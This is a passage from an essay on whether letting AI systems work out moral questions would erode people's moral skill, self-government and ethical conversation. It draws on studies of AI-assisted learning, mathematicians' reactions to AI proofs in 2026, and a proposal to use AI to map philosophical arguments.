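Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report the largest of these experiments, with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Students who could ask GPT-4 anything while practising mathematics did 48% better on the practice problems than students without it. In a later exam without GPT-4, they did 17% worse than the students who had never had it. A third group, using a version that gave hints but held back the answers, did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as the students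 who had never had AI.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, found a similar effect in adults. They asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do much better than those who let it write the code.

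These people were learning something new, but Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% when they worked without it. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may have changed too.

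The closest study to moral reasoning is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write short essays on questions such as whether true loyalty requires unconditional support. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people who had used ChatGPT had trouble quoting from their own essays, compared with 2 of the 18 who had written without any tools. This suggests that the ChatGPT users hadn't thought very hard about their topics, but it doesn't show that they had become worse at thinking about them.

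People who let AI do a task for them often learn less, and may lose skill they already had. It is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that the same is true of moral skill. The results suggest that much of the loss is avoidable, since the students who got hints did no worse in the exam. A machine that asked people what they thought before offering its own view might do little harm.

If people lost their moral skill and the machines went wrong together, nobody would be able to notice. That makes the loss more serious than the loss of skill at working out square roots by hand, which few people now have. People who can't do square roots can still tell when a calculator is broken, because it gives different answers from every other calculator.

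### Self-government

A people can govern itself without drafting its own laws. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau noted that most Greek cities used to ask foreigners to draft theirs. He thought that finding the best rules for a society would take a superior intelligence that could see all human passions without feeling any of them. AI companies hope to sell something like this. But Rousseau insisted that whoever drafts the laws must have no power to enact them, and that only a free vote of the people could do so.

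On Rousseau's view, then, people still govern themselves when a machine works out the answer, so long as they can refuse it. The difficulty is making sure they can still use that power. Imagine a parliament that receives ten proposals a year from a machine about how hospitals should share out scarce organs. In the first year it rejects two. Both rejections turn out badly, so it rejects only one the next year, and after twenty years it hasn't rejected any for a decade. The members can still vote against a proposal, but none of them has ever had to think about how organs should be shared out.

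People who always accept a machine's moral proposals, but could refuse them, may not have lost any self-government yet, just as a patient who always follows her doctor's advice is still in charge of her own body. They would find out how much they had lost if the machine made a terrible proposal. The power to refuse is only worth much to people who can tell when to use it, so self-government depends on at least some of them keeping their moral skill.

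### Conversation

In his essay for the Hastings Center, Tod Chambers says that the true value of bioethics is in people's engagement with each other and in their conversations "to raise new questions and find new answers". He expects this to keep humans essential to the field. But people could no longer have that sort of conversation if machines had already raised the questions and found the answers.

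The mathematician Steven Strogatz feels that he has lost a conversation of this kind. In *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026), he describes a letter in which Archimedes wrote that many others would add to his theorems. Strogatz feels as if Archimedes was writing to people like him. That conversation needs open problems, because Archimedes was inviting later mathematicians to solve what he couldn't.

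People would still need most of their conversations about ethics even if machines could supply the answers. Suppose a brother and sister have to decide whether their mother should move into a care home. A machine might work out what would be best, but they would still have to talk, because the sister needs to say that she can't manage any more, the brother needs to admit that he has left it all to her, and their mother will want to know that they both meant it. Knowing the answer beforehand might even help, since they could stop arguing about the home and discuss what was really bothering them.

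### Chess, marathons and mathematics

Chambers points out that chess tournaments continued after computers beat the best players, and that bicycles and cars did not end marathons. The comparison is good evidence that people will go on enjoying things that machines do better, but poor evidence about work that other people need, such as helping a hospital decide who gets a kidney. When people need help, they care more about the result than about keeping the activity human, just as they would want an ambulance for a runner who collapsed during a marathon.

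Jason Polak, commenting on Lederman's essay, says that people watch the high jump to see a human jump, but are interested in intellectual work for the final product. He adds that computers have made top-level chess less interesting, because so much of it is now technical preparation. Lederman replied that people might come to value intellectual work differently, though this would happen only if they wanted to. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to a machine in 2016, later retired and said that his entire world had been collapsing.

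Mathematics is a closer comparison, because people outside the field use its results and universities pay people to find them. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. According to *Reports of my death have been exaggerated* (Hart, 2026), the company released 722 more papers on 6 October. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

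Many mathematicians were miserable. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, said after the October release, "They have annihilated my field of research." Thompson quotes him as saying he had cried and woken his daughter. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. A PhD student told Buzzard about getting stuck on a step in a proof, seeing ChatGPT do that step at the first attempt, and wondering what the point was.

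They say that most of what they have kept is understanding. Sarah Hart compares mathematics to climbing a mountain, where taking a helicopter would be faster but would miss the point. She also thinks that proving theorems teaches habits of mind that will always be worth learning, such as defining terms and not accepting things without proof.

Some mathematicians said that their work was about more than proving theorems long before they had any need to say so. William Thurston argued in 1994 that what mathematicians contribute is human understanding, and Bessis opens his essay by quoting Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is not "theorems, by themselves". Others may have changed their minds more recently. Buzzard thinks that a few years ago many mathematicians would happily have agreed that the biggest prizes go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. Hart is amused to see colleagues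 discover the importance of explaining mathematics, when twenty years ago most departments looked down on it.

De Toffoli and Duede explain in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that, for most of history, being sure a theorem was true came together with understanding why. To prove a theorem, somebody had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and could then share them. A proof also let readers check the result without trusting anyone. Now a machine can produce a proof that another machine checks, so everyone can be sure the theorem is true without anybody understanding why.

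The consolation also offers little to people who don't have a job yet. Hampshire (2026), in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, calls himself an "embryonic" mathematician and has heard that he can still learn mathematics, teach it and write proofs for fun. He thinks nobody will pay for this, because universities pay mathematicians to prove theorems, and that he may have to do it in the evenings. Young ethicists could have much the same worry about their own work.

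#### How ethics differs

Moral questions differ from a problem like the Riemann hypothesis because everyone has to live by some answer to them. A person who has never thought about whether fish matter morally still either eats them or doesn't.

A better answer is much more valuable in ethics than in mathematics, and withholding it is much harder to excuse, because a delay in correcting a moral mistake would harm people. Hardly anyone would have suffered if OpenAI had agreed to leave mathematicians a few famous problems for another fifty years.

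Ethics also leaves people more to do than mathematics does. A theorem is finished once someone has proved it, but someone who accepts a rule about keeping promises still has to work out whether she is making excuses. Lederman counts "self-fashioning", the work of becoming the sort of person one is, as the one job that no machine can take, and ethics involves a lot of it.

People might give up their moral practice in return for a theory that nobody can check. That would be a worse trade than the one mathematicians made, because mathematicians at least know that the machine's theorems are true.

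### What people would gain

If the theories were good, they would mainly benefit people and animals who would otherwise have been wronged. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they thought babies hardly felt pain. If a practice harms ten thousand babies a year, ending it twenty years sooner spares two hundred thousand. A machine that checked every common medical practice for suffering it might cause could have raised the problem decades earlier, though doctors would still have had to take the warning seriously.

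Machines could also study the treatment of beings that philosophers neglect, such as farmed fish. Alison Mood and colleagues (2023) estimated that people killed between 78 and 171 billion farmed fish for food in 2019. Very few people think professionally about what anyone owes to fish, but an AI company could set ten thousand copies of a model to work on the question tomorrow. The models would need some prompting, since their training data probably contains far more text about cooking fish than about the ethics of killing them.

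Claude's reply to Chambers, in the comments on the Hastings Center essay, is a small example. Doctors ask children to assent to treatment but override them if they refuse something important. Claude objected that a child's assent therefore counts only when it agrees with what the adults were going to do anyway. It suggested judging separately how dangerous a decision is and how far the child is entitled to be wrong about it, so that a nine-year-old might be free to keep a scar but not to refuse a vital drug. Claude admitted that this resembles existing ideas in disability ethics. It also chose paediatric ethics because it took that to be its reader's field, so it didn't arrive at the subject of children independently. The point is still a good one, and producing it took almost no effort.

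Greater consistency would matter most to people at the mercy of officials. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. At least one of those judges was doing something badly wrong. A machine that applied one standard to everyone would remove such differences, but if the standard were too harsh, no applicant would have the chance of getting a more lenient judge.

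People without training would gain too. Thompson reports that Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China, used ChatGPT to solve Crouzeix's conjecture, which professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Most people who need help with ethics want something more modest. A nurse in a small hospital with no ethicist may want to know what she has overlooked, and she can judge whether a machine's list is useful. But if she wants a verdict, she is worse off than Jin, because several mathematicians could check his result and confirm it.

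The losses would fall on different people. The chance to be first matters mainly to a few thousand academics, and it would be hard to weigh against the babies. Losing moral skill and self-government would affect everyone, including the people the machines are meant to help.

### A map of the arguments

People could keep most of these goods if they used machines to find their way around philosophy but did the philosophising themselves. Max Noichl proposed this in a prize-winning 2024 essay for AI Impacts. He thinks of philosophy as a huge net of connected arguments, in which accepting or denying one premise affects many others. Nobody sees the whole net, because philosophers add to it one essay at a time.

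To show what he meant, Noichl made a map of 1,025 articles on the philosophy of AI. One program picked out phrases that might name a philosophical position. For each article, GPT-4o then recorded which positions were discussed, how the author defined them, and the passage where the author took a side. It also scored the author's stance from −1 (against) to 1 (for). This produced 6,059 positions. Noichl then placed articles on similar topics near each other and separated those that took opposite sides. On the map, articles that defend utilitarianism form a different cluster from nearby ones that reject it.

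A map of the literature on discounting would help an official who had to choose a rate. She could see which premises each side accepts, which objections nobody has answered, and where economists and philosophers are arguing about different things. She would still have to decide for herself. She would also depend on GPT-4o's reading of a thousand articles, but it recorded the passages, so she could check any that surprised her.

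Noichl's proposal protects discovery, skill and conversation better than full automation would, but he made it because the models of 2024 weren't good enough to do more. When he had them debate each other, they mostly repeated commonplaces. By October 2026, Strohmaier was predicting and endorsing a future in which AI drives a significant share of philosophical research. Anyone who still wants to limit machines to drawing maps needs a reason that doesn't depend on their being bad at philosophy.

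The goods at risk give some reason to leave the philosophising to people, but a strict division of labour would also have a drawback. Suppose a model mapping the ethics of medicine in 1975 found that none of the articles discussed whether newborns feel pain during surgery. Under a strict division, it would have to draw the map without reporting the gap. A better rule would let it report the gap and leave people to decide what to do about it.
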